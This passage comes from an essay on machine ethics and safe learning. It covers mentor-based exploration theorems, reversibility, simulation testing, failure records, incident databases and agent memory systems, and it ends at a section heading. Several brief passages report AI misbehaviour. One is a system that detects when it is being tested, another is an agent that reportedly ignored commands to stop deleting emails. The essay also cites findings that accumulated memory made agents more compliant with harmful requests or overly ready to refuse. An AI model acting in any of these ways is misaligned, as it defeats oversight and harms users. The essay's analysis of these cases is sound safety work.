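Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study how much an agent must explore to do well in every environment. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its situation at that time. They assume the real environment has no "heaven", meaning the agent's prospects never approach maximal reward forever. They prove that such an agent will either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent ends up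 destroyed or incapacitated.

An agent might press an unmarked button many times and gain nothing. In one possible environment, which matches everything it has seen, the next press brings maximal reward forever. If the agent must do well in every possible environment, it can't ignore that one, so it has to press again, and it has to keep trying every other sequence of actions for the same reason. If one of those sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

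The theorem shows that designers shouldn't aim for a system that eventually tests everything. It concerns the very long run, so it doesn't show that a hospital system will kill someone if it tries one new thing. By the theorem's standard of optimality, even an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, because nothing it could do from there would help.

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who takes over more often when the agent expects to learn more from the mentor's exploration. In the long run, their agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The mentor must be trusted not to cause a disaster, but doesn't have to be the best at the task or even be able to recognize every dangerous action.

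Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. In their model, each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of those chances. An agent with a 99.9% chance each time has only about a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe, so a good average isn't enough. The agent never observes these probabilities. It can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do.

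The researchers assume that when the agent applies what it learned in one situation to another, the added risk is at most proportional to the difference between them. Their first theorem shows that, even so, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, although the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. This holds even if the agent knows in advance which situations will come up. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next. The agent can't ask about most of the regions, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain.

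The second theorem also assumes that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a family of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. For example, the agent might know that a doctor always decides by a cut-off on one blood test, but not what the cut-off is. For some families, including this one, the proof also requires the cases to be somewhat random. The agent's algorithm favours policies that have matched the mentor's decisions so far. It asks for help unless the new case is close enough to an earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action. Over a long enough run, the agent becomes almost as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

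*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents whose actions change what they face next. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two unmarked actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can only guess. The paper proves that, with a mentor and similar assumptions, an agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero. The comparison starts the agent and mentor from the same place, so if the agent ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven, the shortfall includes the full difference in reward, even if the agent does as well as it can in Hell.

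The number of questions can still be very large. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T decisions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million decisions is 100,000 questions with two numbers and about 530,000 with ten, and describing an emergency patient takes far more than ten.

The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar case. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. The two spots probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a system that compared only sizes would go wrong. Drug interactions cause this kind of jump, since a drug may be safe for one patient and dangerous for another whose medication list differs by one line.

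### Building caution into the agent

An agent can also be made wary of anything new. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), by Ebtekar and Cohen, the real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Long experience of good rewards makes this seem unlikely in familiar conditions. When something new happens, experience is a weaker guide and the agent's expected value drops. If it reaches −1 or lower, a mentor takes over. With L set at 999, a 0.2% chance of getting the worst reward from then on is enough:

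0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent won't cause a given event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognize the event, so the protection works best for events that are simple to describe. "Drug A and drug B given together" is fairly simple to describe, but "a patient's trust betrayed" probably isn't.

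The drawback of this caution is that the agent responds to good surprises as it does to bad ones, and may never find a treatment that its mentors wouldn't have tried. The agent in the proof is also idealized, and no computer could run it exactly.

Sometimes there is no mentor to take over. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can only act or abstain. Acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, while abstaining always gives 0. If extremely unfamiliar cases are common enough, an agent that acts on its first case without checking how unfamiliar that case is can have an infinite expected loss. But if every case is very unfamiliar, acting might be right every time or disastrous every time, and even a cautious agent can't safely find out which.

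The algorithm abstains on the most unfamiliar cases. On less unfamiliar ones, it acts until the results show that acting does harm. In a hospital, this would mean harming patients before the algorithm stopped acting. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe, but in triage a patient can get worse while waiting.

### Choosing an act that can be undone

If a system can't get an answer in time, it can look for an option that can be reversed later. Cohen and colleagues list earlier work on agents that take only actions after which they can probably return to their previous state. Suppose the care home's assistant had some doubt about the daughter. It couldn't take back the appointment time once it had told her, but if it said that a member of staff would call her back, the staff could still give her the time an hour later.

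The system needs a way to identify which acts are reversible. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and others that learns to do this from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, the method treats the change as irreversible. A program trained on enough examples of cooking would learn that broken eggs don't become whole again. But the method needs many examples, so it is little help with an act that nobody has tried.

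Preferring reversible actions can do harm if designers define reversibility from the machine's point of view. A delivery robot that waits on a bridge while someone drowns keeps all its own options open, but the person in the water is losing the chance to be rescued. Withholding the triage patient's drug is reversible only while the drug would still work. The test should be whether the people affected could recover, and the answer can change within minutes. Small delays can also add up. A system that postponed a treatment by ten minutes, six times in a row, might classify each postponement as reversible, yet the patient would be treated an hour late.

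### Choosing an act that several theories accept

Sometimes the facts are clear and the doubt is about values. One example is the family who want a robot to talk to a resident with dementia in her dead husband's voice. Someone who cares only about her comfort might approve, while someone who thinks it wrong to deceive her would object. The robot could instead play a real recording of her husband and tell her what it is. That would probably be less comforting, but both sides could accept it.

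A designer could also give each view a weight and add up scores. Suppose the comfort view gets a weight of 0.6 and the honesty view 0.4, with these scores:

| Option | Comfort | Honesty | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the husband | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Play a recording | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recording has the highest total, but imitation would win by 4 to 3.5 if the comfort view had a weight of 0.7. Comparing the totals also assumes that 10 points of comfort matter as much as 10 points of dishonesty, which is part of the disagreement. Looking for an option that everyone accepts avoids the weights, but somebody still has to choose whose views count. If the designer included the view that robots should never discuss the dead, refusal would be the only option acceptable to everyone.

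A compromise between two moral theories can also be worse than following either one. If a patient should get the full dose of a drug under one theory and none under another, half a dose might be too weak to treat the patient but still strong enough to cause a harmful interaction with another drug. If two patients with equal claims need the last bed, there may be no option that is acceptable under every theory.

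Despite these problems, looking for common ground helps settle Anderson and Anderson's dispute with Hooker and Kim. Ethicists who disagree about the best act may still agree that a particular act is acceptable. They might disagree about how much risk to take on the triage patient's behalf, but few would object to telling the staff that nobody has studied the combination. The system can do that immediately, whatever the decision about the drug.

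### Rehearsing decisions in simulation

A hospital can test a system's decisions before any patient depends on them. In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that an emergency stop is a poor main safeguard because someone has to notice the problem first, and the damage may already have begun. They propose an "ethical core", a separate component that generates scenarios and tests the system's decisions in a simulated world while the system keeps working as normal. The core compares those decisions with principles that the system can't change.

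The system shouldn't be able to detect when it is being tested. Arnold and Scheutz cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers designed cars to detect tests and adjust their emissions. They also imagine a self-driving car that gradually stops recognizing pedestrians waiting at intersections, because recognizing them slows it down. Regular tests with simulated pedestrians could reveal this before the car hit someone.

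The roboticist Alan Winfield, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks ethical behaviour requires an agent to predict the consequences of its own and others' actions. But a simulator contains only what its builders know or can work out. If they don't know about the drug interaction, the simulated patient takes both drugs and recovers. Such a simulation does harm because it makes people more confident without giving them any information about the real risk.

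The hospital could learn more by testing the system with information missing. It could delete a known drug interaction from the system's records, present a simulated patient who takes both drugs, and check whether the system reports the gap and contacts a pharmacist. It could then repeat the test with a pharmacist who doesn't answer. These tests can show how the system acts when it lacks information, though not whether the real combination is safe.

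### When the person asked doesn't know either

The theorems about asking for help assume that the mentor always has an answer, and their guarantees depend on the quality of those answers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the job. Even an excellent mentor may be guessing in a situation that is new to everyone.

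The pharmacist may know how the body breaks down each drug without ever having seen the triage patient's combination. If that knowledge cut the chance of a serious error from 10% to 4%, asking would be worthwhile as long as the delay did no more harm than a 6% chance of a serious error. Asking a colleague who knew nothing relevant would leave the chance at 10%, so accuracy would not justify any delay. There can be reasons to ask other than accuracy. A patient who is well enough to answer has a right to say how much risk to accept, even if they know no more about the drugs than the system does.

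A guess can also turn into a precedent. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm, the agent stores the mentor's answer and can take the same action in similar cases without asking again. If the pharmacist guesses that the combination is safe, the next patient may get it without further discussion. So the person asked needs to be able to answer "I don't know", and the system should store that answer as an open question.

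A system that needs help should also ask early. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor inherits whatever situation earlier actions have created. An excellent driver who gets control half a second before a crash can't do much to avoid it. The triage system should contact the pharmacist as soon as it sees the patient's medication list, while the doctor still has other options. If the pharmacist doesn't know either, one of those options may be a well-studied drug that works almost as well.

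## Recording failures and learning from them

Suppose the triage system recommends the drug, the patient collapses, and doctors trace the collapse to the unstudied interaction. If somebody records what happened and the system uses that record, the next patient who takes both drugs is no longer a novel case. A failure record is a lasting, inspectable log of a system's mistakes that people or the system itself use to change later decisions. It can't help the first patient, but it can help the hospital avoid repeating the mistake.

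### From one mistake to a rule

An entry has to include what the system knew when it decided, because a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. In the earlier calculation, giving the drug was better than waiting if the chance of a dangerous interaction was below about 14%. If pharmacologists had good grounds for putting it at 5%, the recommendation was sound even though this patient had the interaction. The record should also include reckless recommendations that happened to hurt nobody.

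Somebody also has to judge what counts as a failure, and that judgment depends on their moral standard. If a care-home robot tells the nurse that a resident has refused a pill, the ethicists whom Anderson and Anderson relied on would record a violation of the resident's autonomy, while Hooker and Kim, on their assumptions about the case, would record no failure.

The entry then has to become a rule that covers other patients. One collapse is consistent with all of these:

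- Don't give drug A together with drug B.
- Don't give any combination that nobody has studied.
- Before recommending a combination that nobody has studied, tell the staff so and contact a pharmacist.

The ban on combining A with B prevents only an exact repetition. The ban on all unstudied combinations could deny treatment to patients who already take several drugs. The rule to contact a pharmacist is probably the most useful, but choosing it over the other two requires an explanation of the collapse. If the cause was a mistyped dose, none of the three rules would address it.

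How much one failure should change the next decision depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose pharmacologists think the chance of a dangerous interaction is either 1% or 30%, and consider the two equally likely. Their average estimate is 15.5%, which is above the threshold for waiting, so the system should wait. After one bad reaction, the higher figure is 30 times as likely as the lower one, and the estimate for the next patient rises to about 29%. If the first patient had been fine, the estimate would have fallen only to about 13%. A bad reaction changes the estimate more than a good outcome does, but 13% is below the threshold, so one good outcome would be enough to change the recommendation.

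Harm caused by delay is easy to miss. If the system withholds the drug and the patient dies of the original illness, the staff may blame the illness. A system that learns from a record with many harmful actions and few harmful delays will become more likely to delay.

### Arkin's simulated guilt

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam published an early system of this kind for armed robots, called an "ethical adaptor". *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes how it works alongside a rule-based governor that blocks attacks forbidden by the laws of war. The adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. It keeps a running total called guilt, although the researchers stress that the robot doesn't feel anything.

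Before firing, the robot estimates how many bystanders its attack will hurt and how much civilian property it will damage. Afterwards it compares the estimate with what its sensors and ground forces report. If the real damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, guilt rises. Criticism from a human operator can also raise it. For robot i in situation j, the increase is:

Guiltᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ), where βⱼ = Σₖ σₖβⱼₖ + τ

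Each βⱼₖ is the amount of one kind of damage, and σₖ is its weight. The operator can adjust the total through τ. The threshold θᵢ is specific to the robot, and aⱼ reduces guilt on important missions.

In one simulation, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no harm to noncombatants. The bomb kills two of them and badly damages a building. Arkin and colleagues leave out θ and τ when they work through this example:

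| Damage | Weight | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The total is 77. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75 and guilt rises by 57.75. This exceeds the threshold for bombs, and the adaptor switches them off for the rest of the mission. The robot attacks its next target with missiles and causes more noncombatant casualties. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the robot loses all its weapons but can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, though an operator can override the restriction.

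This mechanism needs no earlier cases and no explanation of what went wrong. A robot whose estimates are unreliable loses the means to do more damage, but the mechanism does not improve those estimates. In the simulation, the robot underestimated the harm again with a different weapon, and more people were hurt before the limit took effect. Arkin and colleagues had designed a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions to the governor's rules, but had not built it. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that guilt software can only work after the fact. This is true of any failure record, so the robot also needs a governor.

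Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily as placeholders, but they illustrate how much what a system learns from a record depends on who sets them. One unit of excess damage to a building counts 25 times as much as a noncombatant death that the target was important enough to justify. On a high-priority mission, the same attack would have added only 38.5 points.

In a shorter paper, *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the approach to compassion and remorse in robots that care for children or elderly people. In the weapons version, weapons can be ranked from more to less destructive, and the design treats not firing as safe. Those advantages would be hard to reproduce in care. A triage system that could no longer recommend treatment after one bad reaction might harm the next patient by recommending nothing. The hospital would need a fallback for each disabled option,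 such as sending the case straight to a doctor.

### Records that organizations share

A new system has no failures of its own to learn from, but it can start by learning from other people's. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that this was the idea behind the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. When McGregor began work on it in late 2018, aviation and nuclear power systematically recorded their failures, but AI companies had no shared record and kept repeating each other's mistakes.

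*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. In one, on March 22, 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. In another, two days later, a robot from a different company, Coco, reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in the same city. If Coco's robot also had trouble with glass, a prompt warning from Serve might have prevented the second crash.

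The warning would have to mention glass, because a robot that had learned only to avoid bus shelters could still run into a glass door. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues more generally that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing repeats as its metadata, the structured analysis attached to each incident.

Editors also have to decide what belongs in the collection, and they increasingly use AI to help. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses AI to explain its classifications. In one case, the monitor classified malicious code that gave attackers control of industrial systems as an incident because the harm was already happening, not just a potential risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the number of reports is making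 human review impractical, so its tracker uses language models to classify them. If these models have the same moral blind spots as the systems they review, they may misclassify the failures that those systems most need to learn from.

Incident counts are also a poor guide to risk. Atherton's list includes many incidents from Kosovo, partly because Atherton searched for older local reports there. A hospital that found three bad reactions to a drug combination in a shared database would know that the danger was real. To estimate how likely a reaction was, it would also need to know how many patients had taken the combination without harm.

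Companies know the most about their own failures and have a strong reason not to write them down. McGregor points out that lawyers suing a company can demand its internal records and would hope to find a detailed account of a harm and its causes. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability.

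McGregor also wants AI companies to adopt aviation's blameless safety culture, in which people report failures because they expect reporting to prevent a repeat rather than lead to punishment. A hospital that disciplined nurses for reporting errors would soon have few errors on record, and an administrator could easily mistake that for safety.

### Agents that keep notes on their mistakes

Language-model agents can now keep such a record themselves. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) gives agents a memory that starts empty. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and extracts lessons from the attempt. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks and adds them to its instructions. The lessons are stored as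 text and the underlying model doesn't change, so people can read the lessons and delete bad ones.

The researchers tested this on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, the success rates on shopping tasks were:

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| Lessons from successes only | 46.5% |
| Lessons from successes and failures | 49.7% |

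Most of the improvement came from successes. Failures added 3.2 percentage points, or about six more tasks out of fewer than 200. An older memory system, designed to store successful routines, dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failures. A memory system therefore has to turn failures into advice the agent can use, not just store them.

The lessons also became more general with experience. One lesson about finding user-specific information started as advice to look for navigation links. It later became advice to check that the agent had the right identifier, and eventually to compare what it found with the task's requirements.

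The judge was right about success or failure only 72.7% of the time. To test how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality by flipping some of the correct labels at random. Success rates were similar for judges that were between 70% and 90% accurate. This suggests that the agent can tolerate some random errors, but moral errors are often systematic. A judge that wrongly accepted telling the daughter about her mother's appointment would approve the same mistake every time, and the agent would store it as a success.

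Performance improved further, to 53.0%, when the agent attempted each task five times and compared the attempts to see what made the difference. A hospital could do that with simulated patients but not with real ones, because when a real patient collapses, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. *Memory as Belief* (2026), a more recent memory system, has a sensible rule for such cases. If every attempt at a task failed, the model that writes the lessons may record only a pitfall or a check, never an answer. The collapse would justify a note to check whether anyone has studied the combination, but not a note that withholding the drug is correct, because nobody has tried that on this patient either.

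A memory that makes an agent more capable can also make it less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect lessons from harmless tasks only, using ReasoningBank and another memory design, and then gave them harmful requests. On one browser test, an agent based on GPT-4o carried out 37% of these requests without lessons and 51% with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the figures were 38% and 17%, so the content of the lessons caused the increases.

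None of the lessons was harmful. They described how to complete tasks, such as lighting something in a household, but not when to refrain. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also found that accumulated memory can weaken an agent's safety, and that particular experiences can do so abruptly.

Zhao and colleagues then added experience from harmful tasks. When this experience included the agent's refusals, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse. The triage system could also become too cautious if its record consisted mainly of cases in which it should have withheld a drug. Newer models may handle such memories better than those in these studies. Even so, a hospital should treat a change to the record like a change to the software and repeat its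 safety tests, including tests for excessive caution.

### Principles written from failures

A note about one task covers only similar tasks. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *IterAlign*, developed a method that turns failures into general principles and trains a model to follow them. It starts with prompts designed to provoke bad answers and then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo identifies the model's bad answers.
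2. GPT-4 writes principles that address what those answers have in common.
3. The model uses the principles to revise its bad answers.
4. The researchers train the model on the revised answers.

With the largest set of prompts, the small model Vicuna-7B improved from 79% to 93% on a test of harmlessness. Llama-2-13B-chat, which had already been through extensive safety training, stayed at 91%. On questions that invite common misconceptions, human raters found 29% of Vicuna-13B's answers satisfactory before the process and 44% afterwards.

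The early principles were broad, such as not encouraging violence, while later ones addressed narrower faults, such as errors in arithmetic. One supposed principle for Vicuna-13B was only a remark that a message was neutral because it was an internal thought, and a human editor would have deleted it.

Chen and colleagues say their method isn't influenced by the biases of people who write principles by hand. But they named helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the goals in their instructions to GPT-4, and they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge which answers fell short. The judge found nothing wrong with any of the model's revised answers, which is evidence that the model had learned to satisfy this particular judge. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained this way will probably be no safer than the stronger model that supervises it. No principle will address a new kind of wrong that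 neither model detects.

In *Rights from Wrongs*, the law professor Alan Dershowitz (2004) gives a similar account of where human rights come from. He argues that people invent rights in response to injustices they never want to see again, rather than discovering them in religion or nature. Publishers Weekly's review gives the example of genocide, which people came to regard as a violation of human rights only after they had seen it happen.

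This order might work because, according to the publisher, Hachette Book Group, justice is hard to define, whereas injustice is "immediate, intuitive, widely agreed upon and very tangible". If that is right, machine ethicists could agree on a list of failures without first agreeing on a theory. For example, two doctors might disagree about whether children should have priority for the last bed, but both would probably call it a failure if a patient died in a corridor because the triage form had no box for their condition.

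Internet Infidels' *Review of Rights From Wrongs* (2006) objects that Dershowitz never explains how people would agree on which experiences were wrongs. Majority vote is an awkward answer because rights are supposed to protect minorities from majorities. People can also agree that something was wrong but disagree about whether anyone has learned from it. Dershowitz thinks the United States showed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that it had learned from interning 117,000 Japanese Americans in the Second World War. The reviewer doubts this and compares the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks, with the Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798.

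Dershowitz would normally let the majority decide, but would put a right above ordinary legislation if it was clearly necessary to prevent serious wrongs. He would still let people revise such a right. A hospital could treat rules from its failure record the same way. Staff in a hurry shouldn't be able to switch off the warning about unstudied combinations, but a committee should be able to remove a combination from the list once a proper study has found it safe.

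### Axioms for an empty record

The design by Gomez, who gave the bootstrap problem its name, combines a failure record with starting rules that apply while the record is still empty. Gomez had spent 16 years in corporate operations and wanted to stop AI systems from losing track of long projects. The design, called RoseOS, has four axioms:

| Axiom | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Non-harm | Assess six kinds of harm separately, and state and justify any trade-off between them |
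| Consent or stewardship | Get permission from people who can give it; for those who can't, keep as many future choices open as possible |
| Truth and transparency | Avoid deception, mark uncertainty and keep its reasoning open to inspection |
| Several viewpoints | Before a major decision, consider the perspectives of two parties and a third based on the axioms and past failures |

The six kinds of harm are physical harm, psychological harm, loss of autonomy, deception or hidden information, damage to relationships, and harm to the environment or the future.

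In the triage case, the truth axiom clearly and correctly requires the system to tell the staff that nobody has studied the combination. The consent axiom requires the system to ask a patient who is well enough to answer. The axioms help much less with the decision about the drug. A dangerous interaction and an untreated illness are both physical harms, so separating harms into six kinds doesn't show the conflict between them.

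The rule for patients who can't consent has the same difficulty. Gomez's example is a child with cancer, for whom chemotherapy preserves future choices that the disease would take away. For the triage patient, either the drug or the delay could end all future choices, and the axiom doesn't help determine which is more likely to do so. When different kinds of harm conflict, the design requires the system to explain the trade-off but, like Ross's prima facie duties, provides no way to decide it.

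Gomez calls an entry in the failure record a scar. It contains an identification number, the time, the rule that the system broke, the evidence, a plan for correcting the fault, and a status that moves from "open wound" through "healing" to "healed". In the sample entry, an AI tutor wrongly told a student that lists in the programming language Python can't be changed, and the user corrected it. The plan is to verify claims about syntax before stating them confidently, and the status is "healed".

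The entry is specific enough for anyone to check the error. But it doesn't show that the tutor had stopped making such claims, so "healed" seems to mean only that there was a plan. A few new questions about syntax would have tested this. The error also entered the log because this user knew Python. A beginner might have believed the tutor, and then no scar would have been recorded.

The design also has stop rules, which are conditions under which the system must halt and wait for a human:

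- "Drift", its measure of how far the system has wandered from the user's goals, exceeds 6%.
- The system makes three or more false claims within 24 hours.
- Any critical failure occurs.

A milder rule requires the system to check in with a user who seems to have lost interest. Like Arkin's weapon limits, all these rules respond to something that has already gone wrong. They also need enforcement from outside the model, because if one model measures its own drift, writes its own log and decides when to halt, a single fault in its judgment can disable all three. Atherton lists a February 2026 incident in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite commands to stop.

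### What the RoseOS trial measured

Gomez tested the design in about 150 conversations totalling some 4 million characters. The average drift was 0.8%, and no stop rule was triggered. The formula for drift is:

Drift% = (Topic + Intent + Context) / 3

Topic is the percentage of responses that address the user's question, Intent is the percentage that serve the user's goal, and Context is the percentage that build properly on the earlier conversation. Because all three are success rates, a system that scored 99, 99 and 99.6 would have 99.2% drift and would have to halt even though it was working well. Gomez presumably meant to subtract the average from 100, which gives 0.8%.

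The corrected formula can still hide a serious problem. Suppose 17% of a system's responses fail to serve the user's goal, but the system scores 100 on the other two measures. Its drift is about 5.7%, which is below the limit, so the system continues operating.

More importantly, drift measures whether a system stays on task, and a system can stay on task while acting wrongly. When the care home's assistant tells the daughter the time of her mother's appointment, it answers her question, serves her goal and follows the conversation, so its drift is zero. If it refused in order to protect her mother, its drift would be higher. The rule about critical failures might cover this mistake, but only after someone recognized it as a mistake.

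The absence of stops is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each conversation had a 2% chance of triggering one, the chance of getting through 150 independent conversations without any would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The result doesn't rule out a true rate of nearly 2%, which would mean up to four stops a day in a department that saw 200 patients. The conversations probably weren't independent, since they came from one person's work and often from the same long projects. And because no stop rule was triggered, the trial didn't show whether the system would halt if one were.

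Gomez reports that the system logged every misalignment, but finding any it missed would require an independent search of the conversations. After weeks of criticizing the design, an AI evaluator began using the design's format to organize an analysis without being asked, which Gomez also counts as validation. Language models readily copy a format that keeps appearing in a conversation, so this is weak evidence that the format leads to better decisions.

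The models had precedents to draw on throughout the trial. They had already learned a great deal about acceptable behaviour in training, and much of the work was programming and long analysis. On the first day the log was empty, so only the axioms and the models' training could guide a decision. Gomez didn't test the same models without the axioms or the log, so the trial can't show what either contributed.

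The design still has merits. Anyone can inspect its errors, which is much harder when a developer corrects a model by retraining it. A system that must state a conflict between autonomy and physical safety can't trade one for the other unnoticed. Gomez also invites criticism, asking whether the axioms contain hidden values and whether scars are just the postmortems that safety engineers already write. Scars are largely the same as postmortems, which counts in their favour given how well postmortems have served aviation.

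A hospital could test the idea by running two copies of its triage system on simulated patients and giving only one copy a failure record. Some of the simulated cases should involve the same underlying mistake as a recorded failure but look different, such as another unstudied combination in a patient with a different illness. Others should be cases where extra caution would do harm. Doctors who didn't know which copy had the record would grade the decisions. The record could start with failures from other hospitals so it wouldn't be empty on the first day.

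## Whether first principles escape prior intuition

In that test, the doctors' moral intuitions would affect which of the triage system's recommendations they graded as mistakes. Hooker and Kim want machine ethics to do without such intuitions. They write that they have "removed any reliance on human moral intuitions" and that their method calls on human judgment "only in matters of fact". In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson makes the weaker claim that FULL reduces how much moral intuition people have to write into a machine but "may not fully remove it".

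How someone arrives at a principle is separate from what justifies it. A mathematician can guess a theorem and then prove it, and the proof doesn't depend on the guess. Similarly, someone might be sure that lying is wrong long before finding an argument against lying. A principle relies on intuition, as meant here, only if its justification fails without the intuition.

### An audit at four points

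An intuition can enter at four points between a system's starting principles and the verdicts it gives:

| Point | Question for the designers |
|---|---|
| Choosing the axioms | Why these principles and not others? |
| Describing the case | Who decides which features and words go into the description? |
| Weighing conflicts | What settles the matter when two principles or two harms conflict? |
| Deciding what counts as a failure | By what standard did the system go wrong? |

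At each point, an auditor can take three steps:

1. List the choices that the designers made.
2. Replace each choice with one that another reasonable person might make, and see whether any verdict changes.
3. If a verdict changes, ask what supports the original choice. A proof or an observation doesn't rely on moral intuition, but "otherwise the system would permit murder" does.

In the triage calculation, a dangerous drug interaction had a value of −100. If the chance of an interaction is 5%, the system gives the drug at that value but waits at −1,000. If the hospital chose −100 because the patient had said how much risk to accept, the choice rests on a fact about the patient and a principle that patients' wishes count. If a doctor chose it because −1,000 seemed excessive, the choice rests on the doctor's intuition.

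### Choosing the axioms

Hooker and Kim start from the universality of reason (the same reasons justify the same action for anyone), which looks more like a rule of logic than a judgment about a particular case. But universality doesn't lead directly to their three principles. Kim and colleagues say they don't try to defend the specific principles they chose, and refer readers to other philosophers for the arguments.

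The utilitarian principle shows how much first principles can leave undecided. Suppose a nurse has an hour to divide between two patients. One schedule gives them benefits of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. A principle of maximising total benefit favours the first schedule, by 11 to 9, while a principle of helping the worse-off patient as much as possible favours the second. Both principles treat everyone's reasons alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone might defend the second principle, or a mixture of the two, as the rational one. They use simple addition because they think it is close enough for many practical purposes, but that judgment requires a standard for what counts as close enough.

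Hooker and Kim also rely on a judgment about a case when they criticize Anderson and Anderson. If framing an innocent manager would benefit 10,000 shareholders by one point each, Anderson and Anderson's system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to forbid it. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim object that the value of the manager's autonomy shouldn't depend on how many people would gain from violating it. This is a good objection, but it would persuade only someone who already thinks that framing the manager is wrong in both cases. A utilitarian would accept a system that permitted it when enough people gained.

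The important choice in FULL is how to read Kant. Olson chose the reading that tests whether an action would still achieve its purpose, partly because it handles "notoriously difficult cases" such as violence. Those cases are difficult for the rival reading only because people already know that murder is wrong and want the theory to forbid it. Olson gives other reasons, such as not having to assume that people have built-in natural purposes. A Kantian could also argue for the reading from what it means to pursue an end, and use the verdict on murder only as a check. Whether FULL is independent of prior intuition here depends on that argument, which Olson leaves to Korsgaard and O'Neill.

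Some Kantians don't seek independence from prior intuition. In *Moral Construction as a Task*, Hill (2007) defends a broadly Kantian method for working out specific moral principles, but doesn't suggest that people can construct them from "morally neutral or value-free assumptions". In Hill's version, the people who choose the principles already care about humanity as an end in itself. Hill also points out that Kant begins the *Groundwork* with common moral beliefs and asks what they presuppose. That part of Kant's argument can persuade only readers who share those beliefs.

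The RoseOS axioms are the easiest to assess. Gomez's *Solving the Ethical Bootstrap Problem* says that they made explicit some patterns about harm, consent and responsibility that the author had been "using intuitively". Gomez traces these patterns to engineering needs, such as leaving a record of each failure. Those needs explain the failure log, but not why a guardian should preserve a child's future choices instead of following the child's present wishes as far as possible. A child who refused chemotherapy would get it under the first rule and might not under the second.

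### Describing the case

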